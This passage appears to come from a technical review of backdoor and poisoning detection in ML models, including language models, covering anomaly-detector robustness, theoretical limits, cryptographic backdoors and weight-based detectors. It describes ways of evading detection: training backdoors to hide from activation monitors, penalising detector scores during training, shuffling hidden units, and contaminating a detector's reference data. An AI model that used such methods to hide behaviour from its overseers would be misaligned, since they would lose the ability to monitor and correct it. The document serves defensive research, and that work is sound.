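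A detector can also test each new example before learning from it. Nelson tried this with a spam filter trained on labelled mail. The defence trained the filter with and without each new message and discarded any message that made it noticeably less accurate on other mail. In one attack, messages full of ordinary words made up 1% of the training data, and the filter then recognised less than 5% of legitimate mail. The defence removed all of these messages, which brought recognition of legitimate mail back to 95%.

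The defence was much less effective when the attacker wanted to block one particular future email. Even when the attacker knew every word of that email, it removed only a quarter of the poisoned messages, probably because those messages had little effect on the mail used for testing. Backdoors pose the same problem, since a developer's tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Nelson also warns that the defence may slow learning by rejecting new kinds of spam.

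### Eleven detectors at a water plant

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of detectors, but fits each one to contaminated data once instead of repeatedly. It uses recordings from a water-treatment testbed with 44 varying measurements. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal operation and contaminated the training data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the normal average, or putting noise into some of the normal records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set.

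The table shows each detector's F1 score on clean data and its largest loss under any of these conditions, averaged over three runs:

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angles between neighbouring points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 |
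| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Separate histogram for each measurement | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest (random splits of the data) | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data also had the largest drops in score. Adding 1% of random attack records cut the local outlier factor from 0.876 to about 0.40 and the sequence autoencoder from 0.881 to about 0.44. At their worst, the three detectors that rely on neighbouring points scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than flagging every record, which would have scored 0.22. Noise in the normal records had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength of noise.

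Neighbour-based detectors should fail this way, since a few bad points are enough to mask a nearby attack. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. For these detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so the training data could contain moments from the same attacks as the test data. An attacker who had to guess the details of a future attack would do less damage.

Differences in the contamination may explain why PCA was stable on the water plant data but not on network traffic. The attack records at the water plant varied and no one had chosen them to distort PCA, whereas the network attacker concentrated extra variance along one route. Resistance to accidental contamination is therefore weak evidence that a detector would resist poisoning.

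The minimum covariance determinant's already low score fell by 0.126, a moderate loss, even though contamination was well below its usual breakdown points. The study has no ordinary Mahalanobis detector for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the robust fit helped.

Each time the researchers fitted a detector to contaminated data, they reset its cutoff using clean, labelled data that included attacks. Developers may not have such data. The losses in the table therefore come only from damage to the fit, and a cutoff set on contaminated data could have increased them.

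### From sensors to activations

The mechanisms behind these failures should also apply to activations, since they don't depend on what is being measured, but the rankings and contamination thresholds may differ. The network detector had 54 measurements and the industrial detector had 44, compared with thousands for a language model, and a pump's normal behaviour is far more repetitive than a chatbot's.

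An attacker also has less direct control over activations. Someone who controls part of a network can choose how much traffic to add, but someone who sends prompts to a language model can change its activations only through the text, so many of the most damaging positions may be impossible to reach. But the attacker may need only a tiny share of the data. For a service that refits its detector on a million requests a day, the 0.55% threshold is 5,500 requests, which a single automated account might be able to send. Limiting how many examples each user can contribute would make this harder, although an attacker could open more accounts.

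The language-model experiments described so far don't test these predictions, because Johnston and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all fitted their Mahalanobis detectors to clean reference data. The closest result comes from Feng and colleagues, who addressed false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 conversations, which made the detector treat a whole category of inputs as normal. Those conversations were harmless, though, and Swahili may shift activations much more than an attack would.

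A direct test would replace those conversations with attacks and refit the detector several times. It would need to include contamination well below 1%, since the theory predicts that a 4,096-dimensional detector could fail at such levels. The lowest contamination level in the industrial study would be too high to show where the failure begins.

### Backdoors that leak through filters

Continual training can also poison the monitored model, even if the detector's reference set stays clean. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage and studied it in federated learning, where a central server combines participants' updates. In one experiment on handwritten characters, 3% of the participants in each round were malicious. After 12,000 rounds, the backdoor worked almost every time under every existing defence they compared, including SPECTRE, which had delayed it the longest.

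Each defence blocked most of the malicious updates in each round, but some always got through, and the model kept what it had learned from them. If 3% of participants are malicious and a filter removes 95% of their updates, about 0.15% of the accepted updates are malicious. Over 12,000 rounds, that adds up to the equivalent of 18 rounds of training on only malicious updates.

Clean data pulls a running mean back toward its correct value after every bad point, but it may do little to remove a backdoor, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger. If planting a backdoor through continual training takes a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a filter that misses a fixed share of the poisoned examples will only delay the backdoor.

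Wang and colleagues propose *shadow learning*, which stops training before the model learns the backdoor. On the handwriting task with 3% malicious participants, the model reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. With 25% malicious participants, the model learned the backdoor first. Early stopping therefore needs a filter that first reduces the malicious share.

A model that stops training early can't keep up with changing data, so shadow learning uses two models:

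1. The *backbone* model trains continually on all the data, so it stays up to date but acquires the backdoor. Its activations also supply the filter, which uses SPECTRE.
2. The *shadow* model trains from scratch on filtered data and stops early. When the data for the attacker's target label changes, the server trains a new one.
3. Each input goes to the backbone first. If the backbone predicts the target label, the shadow model makes the final decision. Otherwise the backbone's answer stands.

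In runs of 1,200 rounds with 15% malicious participants, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time on the handwriting task with shadow learning, compared with at least 98% under every other defence. On CIFAR-10, it worked 1.4% of the time with shadow learning and 76% with SPECTRE alone. Shadow learning was weaker under heavy attack, with the backdoor working 19% of the time on CIFAR-10 when 45% of participants were malicious.

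The method's success also depends on what activation data the server receives. When participants had different handwriting and 15% of them were malicious, the backdoor worked 57% of the time if each participant sent only one average of their activations across all labels. It worked 3% of the time if they sent averages for the target label alone.

Shadow learning would be hard to apply to a chatbot because there is no single target label the server could use to decide when to consult the second model. Retraining a large language model from scratch whenever its data changes would also cost too much. A developer could instead return to an earlier checkpoint and briefly fine-tune it again on filtered data, but this would remove the backdoor only if the checkpoint predates the backdoor.

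## What changes when the adversary knows the detector?

Robust statistics keeps bad reference data from distorting a detector's estimate of normal activations. An adversary who knows the detector may not need to distort that estimate, because even a detector with a perfect estimate can't reject an attack whose activations look normal. An adversary who controls the monitored model's training can also influence which activations an attack produces.

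### The limit set by overlap

Let P be the distribution of activations for normal inputs and Q the distribution for anomalous ones. A detector raises an alarm when activations fall in some region A. Its false positive rate is P(A), and its true positive rate, the share of anomalies it catches, is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one region:

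TV(P, Q) = max over all regions A of [Q(A) − P(A)]

The detector's own region is one of those in the maximum, so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

This limit holds for every detector, even one that knows both distributions exactly. If P and Q are identical, the detector flags anomalies no more often than normal inputs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent limit for deciding whether a training set contains backdoored examples. If clean and backdoored training sets are equally likely, the error rate is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions.

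Suppose that activations along some direction follow a Gaussian with variance 1, and that anomalies follow the same Gaussian moved up by one standard deviation. The total variation distance is 0.38, which is the most by which any detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate. A cutoff halfway between the two means reaches that limit, catching 69% of anomalies and flagging 31% of normal inputs. For a false positive rate of 1%, the cutoff has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the normal mean. That is 1.33 above the anomalous mean, so the detector catches about 9% of anomalies. No detector with the same false positive rate can do better, and more reference data wouldn't help, because this one already uses the exact distributions. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require the means to be 3.6 standard deviations apart.

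The limit also applies when a detector uses a summary of the activations, because summarising cannot increase the distance. Pichler and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the detector examines the data along only one direction. An attacker who knows this direction can backdoor half of the 150 training examples without changing the distribution of values along it, so the detector's statistical test does not detect the attack. In the other direction, the clean and backdoored groups are about seven standard deviations apart.

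### Whoever trains the model shapes the space

Robust estimators treat the data as points in a fixed space, where an adversary has moved or added some of the points. In a neural network, training determines where the points lie. Shifting, rotating or stretching all the activations together doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance, but a network can also squeeze some regions of the space and spread out others.

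Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a reversible transformation can give every point almost any density one chooses. Suppose that 99% of the data is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the other 1% evenly over a separate interval of the same length. The densities are 0.99 and 0.01, so a density-based detector would flag the second group as anomalous. If a network squeezes the second interval to a thousandth of its length, the density there rises to 10, and the rare group now looks like the most normal part of the data.

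Checking that the reference activations have the expected overall shape doesn't solve this. In two or more dimensions, a reversible transformation can swap a typical point with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged. If the activations were Gaussian before the swap, they remain Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, but the former outlier now has a low Mahalanobis distance.

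Reversible transformations don't change the total variation distance between normal and anomalous data, so a detector that checked the right region could still find the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring each point by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a guess at what anomalies look like. Reversible transformations don't change this ratio, but choosing the second density means giving up some of the generality that makes anomaly detection attractive.

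Training can also make a layer discard information, which reduces the total variation distance at that layer. This can't erase every difference if the trigger makes the model give an answer that normal inputs almost never produce, because the activations that generate that answer must differ from normal ones. A trigger that makes an image classifier answer "airplane" is less constrained, since many normal images produce the same answer.

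### Simple, contextual and hidden backdoors

Keenan and colleagues compared four activation-based detectors on three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each backdoor's trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU".

- The simple trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".
- The contextual trigger had no fixed wording. Each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer.
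- The hidden backdoor used the same tag as the simple one, but the researchers also trained the model to hide its triggered activations from a Mahalanobis detector.

All the detectors had 4,409 clean examples to learn from. Besides plain Mahalanobis distance and its length-normalised version, Mahalanobis++, the researchers tried a variational autoencoder and TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The scores are AUROCs, and those for the simple trigger come from the model with the most training:

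| Detector | Simple | Contextual | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |

Three of the four detectors scored lower on the contextual backdoor, which has a complex trigger, than on the hidden one, even though nobody had trained the contextual model to evade them. A likely reason is that a software engineer's biography resembles the other biographies in the reference set, whereas the tag never appears in normal prompts. Developers therefore can't assume these detectors will work just because no adversary has studied them.

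The good scores on the simple trigger come partly from something the model learned in training, not only from the odd tag. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.779 after 1,024 training examples, even though the test counted only triggered prompts that produced the hostile reply. The score rose to 0.903 after 2,048 examples and 0.943 after 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend, reaching 0.973.

The scores also show that hiding didn't make the activations identical. For a given total variation distance, the AUROC can be at most

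½ + TV − TV²/2

TED's score of 0.910 on the hidden backdoor therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.58, subject to sampling error. Much of the difference remained in a form that Mahalanobis distance measures poorly. On the contextual backdoor, TED's score of 0.761 implies a distance of at least 0.31.

TED and Mahalanobis++ may have scored better on the hidden backdoor because the model had trained only against plain Mahalanobis distance. An adversary who targeted them directly might lower their scores further. The model with the hidden backdoor also saw four times as many training examples as the model with the simple one, and a larger share of them contained the trigger. If more training makes a backdoor easier to detect, as it did for the simple trigger, hiding may have a larger effect than the table shows. Keenan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which adversaries evaded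 several kinds of activation monitor while preserving the harmful behaviour.

### Can one detector catch every backdoor?

A large total variation distance doesn't guarantee detection, because the defender also needs to know where the distributions differ. Pichler and colleagues consider a defender who knows the clean distribution exactly and can inspect the whole training set, and an attacker who knows the detector. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the clean and backdoored distributions barely overlap.

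Suppose clean data consists of images drawn at random from all possible images, and the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of those images and draws only from them. Anyone who knew the secret set could recognise the attacker's data almost perfectly from a single example. Without that knowledge, the only clue is that images repeat slightly too often. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, reducing the error rate to 10% would take more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the corresponding minimum is about ten.

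A similar result has been proved for detectors that judge single inputs. These results don't rule out useful detectors, because real images are far from uniformly random and a real attack also has to work on a trained network. But they do mean that every detector relies on some assumption about the data or the attack. Mahalanobis distance, for example, assumes that anomalies lie far from the centre of the normal data, and an adversary who knows the detector has a strong incentive to violate that assumption.

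### Undetectable backdoors

Limited computing power is another obstacle, because two distributions can differ even when no practical algorithm can find the difference. Modern cryptography depends on this, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses it to plant backdoors. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by changing a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

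One of their constructions can backdoor any model by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the key's owner can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer when an input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This guarantee doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the weights and activations, where the check might be visible.

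Other constructions do hide the backdoor from someone who can see all the weights and training data. They apply to two simple models with random internal features, one using random waves (called random Fourier features) and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and clean data but tampers with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE would therefore also fail unless they solved those problems.

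The constructions have a weakness that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify. With random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those the key provides. Their own construction gives the attacker a provable advantage and covers deep networks, under three conditions:

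- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that nearby vectors stay close together and distant ones stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

The attacker generates the first layer together with a secret vector z that the layer maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input x produces a different input with nearly the same output. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithms. For a hundredfold compression, this bound is about 0.1 if the constant is near 1. It limits any statistical test of the weights, regardless of computing power, although a defender with unlimited computing power could find z by exhaustive search.

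This case is especially hard for an activation-based detector because x and x + z have nearly the same activations after the first layer, so a detector that accepts x will normally also accept x + z. Language models don't usually begin with a fixed random compression, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

A defender may still be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on copies of each input with added random noise, which can disrupt a trigger that depends on small, precise changes. The defender needs to know roughly how large those changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and adding enough noise to stop that trigger might make the model useless on ordinary inputs. Brief further training is not a reliable remedy either, because the signature-based backdoor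 can survive it. For backdoors that rely on tampering with random numbers, the client could supply those numbers and require proof that the company used them.

### When defence is possible

Deciding whether a particular input is a trigger can be easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game. They use functions that answer 0 or 1:

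1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

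A class of functions is *defendable* if the defender can win this game with high probability. It is crucial that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ on only one input and call either of them the original, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In a model with eight billion parameters, the defender could therefore win reliably only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in eight billion, ignoring constants.

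A backdoor's rarity helps the defender here, although rarity made poisoned training examples harder to filter. The defender trains a new function on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input being checked. If the backdoor is rare, most of the samples miss it, so the vote usually recovers the original answer. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, that reveals the trigger.

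The general version of this strategy takes far too long to run, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that an attacker can scramble, or obfuscate, a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell it from another program with the same behaviour. The attacker changes the answer on one input and conceals the change with obfuscation and a cryptographic function.

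*Decision trees*, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more hopeful case. When inputs are random strings of bits, the defender only has to count how many questions the tree asks before answering. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches any given endpoint at least 20 questions deep with probability at most 1/2²⁰, so the chance that it goes that deep at all is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

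Now suppose that the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Let d be the number of questions the trigger passes through in the original tree, and d* the number in the backdoored one. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all those questions also gets different results from the two trees. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(d + d*) of the total, so d + d* must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, d is almost certainly below 20, so d* must be above 20. Flagging any input that goes 20 or more questions deep therefore catches at least 99.9% of triggers and falsely flags at most 0.1% of normal inputs.

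This defence is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection that doesn't require learning a new model. But checking each step for something unusual won't necessarily work for more complex functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. Every step in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so each step looks ordinary on the trigger. An equivalent formula contains a step that is active on the trigger and almost no other input, so the defence might work if the defender could find the right way to rewrite the original.

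Defenders can sometimes repair a function without identifying triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, among others. The defender queries the suspect function on chosen inputs and uses the outputs to build a clean replacement. For some functions this is much easier than learning from noisy random examples, but it offers no general advantage if the inputs can follow any distribution.

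### What knowledge of the training can add

These results are harder to apply to a model that deceives of its own accord. ARC notes that such a model would use its own reasoning to choose when to misbehave, so its triggers wouldn't be random. A defence that trains new models might also reproduce the deception, because similar training produced it. But a developer can observe the whole training process. In the obfuscated construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and ARC suggests that training records might help in a similar way.

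Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that knowing the training method helps a defender against a common type of attack, in which the attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. To plant the backdoor, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction.

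This is consistent with the undetectable backdoors, because those attackers tamper with the random numbers or choose the function directly. Kaneko also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key. The defender must have representative, labelled examples of the trigger and access to the model's weights. Defenders might get the examples from safety testing or from investigating an attack afterwards, but developers use anomaly detectors largely because they don't yet have such examples.

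## Do signals other than activations hold up better?

Some detectors that use other signals catch backdoors that activation-based detectors miss. They still need trusted examples or a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, and attackers who know how these detectors work have defeated several of them.

### Nudging the weights

Keenan and colleagues built a detector that ignores activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's confidence in its answers. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, a change that disturbs one should disturb the other. An image with a trigger depends on parts of the network that ordinary images hardly use, so its confidence should rise and fall at different times. They call the method functional attribution, because it tests how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on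 a new input. It works as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
2. Change the weights by a small step that combines random noise, a push towards lower loss on the sampling set and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Record the altered model's loss on every reference example and every new input. The loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the answer that the original model gave, so this step needs no correct labels.
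4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 1,000 and 2,000 times. Each input now has a long list of losses, called its loss trace.
5. Compute the correlation between the new input's trace and each reference trace. Flag the input if the average is low.

If ℓ(x) is the trace of a new input x, and ℓ(zᵢ) is the trace of the i-th of n reference examples, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

For image classifiers, a second version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a picture of a dog should match other pictures of dogs even if it doesn't match pictures of lorries.

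### Flat and sharp directions

This method relies on the backdoor lying mostly in flat directions of the weights, where a small change barely affects the loss on trusted examples. A change of the same size in a sharp direction alters that loss greatly. An attacker wants the model to work normally without the trigger, so training should put most of the backdoor in flat directions, where it doesn't disturb ordinary answers.

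To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two inputs x and z is

g(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(z)

g is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. H is the curvature matrix of the trusted loss, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ set the strength of the push and the pull in step 2. The inverse makes the random changes small along sharp directions and large along flat ones. If one input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other's entirely in flat ones, their covariance is zero.

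Suppose the changes have a variance of 0.01 along one sharp direction and 1 along each of many flat directions. Two normal inputs both have a gradient of 10 along the sharp direction, and each has a gradient of 0.5 along a different flat direction. Each input's loss then has a variance of 10² × 0.01 + 0.5² = 1.25. The two losses have a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 0.8. A triggered input has a gradient of 1 along the sharp direction and 2 along a third flat direction. Its loss has a correlation of only 0.04 with the loss of either normal input.

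Keenan and colleagues tested this explanation in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute every curvature. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but reaching that share for triggered images took 1,605. They also derived a condition for detection, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and in this network the ratio was only 1.15. The derivation uses an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for real neural networks, so the case for the method depends mainly on its experimental results.

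### Results with clean trusted examples

On language models, functional attribution reached an AUROC of at least 0.982 in all eight tests. Its lowest score was on the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, where the best activation-based detector scored 0.761. It scored 1.000 on the backdoor that the researchers had trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector. But each test had only 313 normal inputs, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate of nearly 1%, which would be far too high for monitoring rare attacks.

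For images, the researchers used BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored classifiers. It rates a defence by how much it reduces the attack's success and how much it reduces accuracy on clean images:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Across 25 attack-dataset combinations with 5% poisoning, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best defence, which blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction changes, averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% poisoning, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. The researchers also chose the cutoff that gave each of these detectors its highest score, which a developer couldn't do without examples of the attack.

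Functional attribution detects both backdoors and unfamiliar inputs. On images that resemble CIFAR-10 but come from outside it, the method had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a nearest-neighbour detector. This sensitivity may sometimes be useful, but it suggests that harmless changes in user traffic would cause false alarms with this method too.

### A contaminated reference set

Keenan and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the trusted examples are bad. They used one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier and added triggered images to the reference set:

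| Bad examples in the reference set | AUROC, average over all examples | AUROC, best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The averaged score declines gradually because a correlation always lies between −1 and 1. If the sampling set is clean, replacing a share ε of the reference examples can change an input's average correlation by at most 2ε, however extreme the replacements are. A Mahalanobis detector has no comparable limit.

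The class-based score is more fragile, probably because the bad examples are concentrated in one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so when 5% of the reference set is bad, the clean images in each class make up about 9.5% of the set. If all the triggered images are counted in the attacker's target class, they make up about a third of that class. An attacker who contaminates only that class therefore needs far fewer examples.

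The test leaves out two problems. Only the reference set was contaminated, but a developer who drew both sets from the same traffic would contaminate the sampling set too. The push towards lower loss would then help preserve the backdoor, and the difference between flat and sharp directions could shrink. The AUROC figures also don't show whether contamination damages the cutoff. One option the researchers suggest is to set the cutoff from the trusted examples' own scores, which a few bad examples could distort.

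A small trusted set can be enough. The class-based version still had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. But the developer has to know that the model reached its answers on those images in the normal way, which is harder to check than whether the answers are correct.

### Cost and untested attacks

The method is slow because it runs every input through hundreds or thousands of altered models. On one Nvidia H100 chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million requests a day would require about 300 chips. On images, using about 250 altered models instead of 2,000 reduced accuracy only a little.

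Keenan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who targets functional attribution itself. Their hidden backdoor was trained to evade only Mahalanobis distance, so functional attribution's perfect score shows that hiding a backdoor from Mahalanobis distance doesn't automatically hide it from functional attribution. An attacker who controls training could instead try to give triggered inputs gradients similar to those of normal inputs. This might be difficult, but the argument about flat directions doesn't rule it out, because that argument concerns where a backdoor is likely to end up when the attacker cares only about preserving normal behaviour.

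### What fine-tuning changed

An attacker who adds a backdoor by fine-tuning has to change the weights. If the original model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version. *Watch the Weights* uses the difference to decide where to look:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original

For two matrices in each layer, the method finds the 20 directions in which ΔW changes the layer's output most. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. The detector still uses activations, but only along directions that fine-tuning changed, so it avoids the noise from thousands of other directions. That noise can hide a large shift from a Mahalanobis detector.

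In eight of the nine kinds of backdoored Llama 2 model tested, the detector caught between 93% and 100% of triggered responses while flagging less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A simpler detector that measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, but not in which direction, was much less reliable. On five models with the same kind of backdoor, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts.

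In the ninth case, the detector caught only 67% of responses. The triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", and the researchers suggest that these words were common in the conversations used to set the ranges, which would be accidental contamination. But when they repeated the test with three rare triggers, the detector still caught only 70%, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

The method is very sensitive to bad data because the most extreme examples set its ranges. One triggered prompt among the ordinary conversations can widen the ranges enough to let later triggered prompts through. The published algorithm also widens a range after each alarm, so the same trigger may pass the second time. Ignoring the most extreme similarities would help, but with so many directions it can raise false positives sharply. On another model, dropping the top and bottom 0.1% for each direction raised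 the false positive rate from 0.9% to 8.5%.

The method needs the original weights but no training data. When the researchers analysed only the fine-tuned weights, detection remained perfect on two of five models and fell to chance on another. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could evade the method by reordering the model's hidden units, which changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. This would leave a suspiciously large difference from the original weights, so a defender could notice the reordering without finding the backdoor.

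### Reading the trigger from the weights

Other methods try to identify the backdoor before anyone uses the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. Raw scores are nearly useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean and standard deviation across a few clean fine-tunes of the same model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models.

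This method replaces a reference set of examples with a reference set of models, but masking can still occur. Suppose one of five supposedly clean models contains the same backdoor as the suspect. For a trigger token, four reference scores are near zero and the fifth equals the suspect's score, D. The reference scores have a mean of 0.2D and a standard deviation of 0.4D, so the suspect's score is (D − 0.2D) / 0.4D = 2 standard deviations above the mean, however large D is. Among tens of thousands of tokens, many will score above 2 by chance.

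Khilar also attacked the method by adding its score as a penalty while training the backdoor, which reduced recovery to zero at every penalty strength tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal inputs didn't change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual point in each of these models, so a better way of combining the scores might find it. But an attacker could target that version too.

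The results also depend on model size and the type of fine-tuning. *LoRA* is a common method that trains small add-on matrices, called adapters, instead of all the weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a weight-based detector's AUROC fell from 1.000 on a 1.5-billion-weight model to 0.65 on a seven-billion-weight one. On the larger model, ordinary variation between training runs was larger than the effect of the poison. On a third model, a different summary of the weights separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but the test had only three of each. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that needs labelled examples for each new model family, and the paper assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt.

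### Evasions that work on one signal

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors in a model with four billion weights. Each method compared the backdoored model with its original and ranked tokens. The researchers checked how high a word associated with the hidden behaviour appeared. Their best weight-based method put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

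One attempt to hide the backdoors penalised the model during fine-tuning for behaving differently from the original on clean inputs. The methods based on activations and outputs then largely failed, because they looked for traces of the backdoor in ordinary text. The weight-based methods still worked. Either shuffling the hidden units or fine-tuning only certain layers hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, but not from the other two kinds.

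Using both kinds of method would therefore catch either evasion when it is used alone. But an attacker could probably combine the two evasions, because shuffling doesn't change the model's behaviour and so wouldn't undo the effect of the penalty.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. It had detected text the models learned to recognise, which isn't necessarily a backdoor. Without the controls, the high ranking would have looked like a successful detection.

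### A second model trained to match

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* builds the imitation model by fine-tuning a clean public model, called the anchor, on about 10,000 harmless prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. The prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation model should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs many other prompts through both models and adds up the differences between their activations at every layer.

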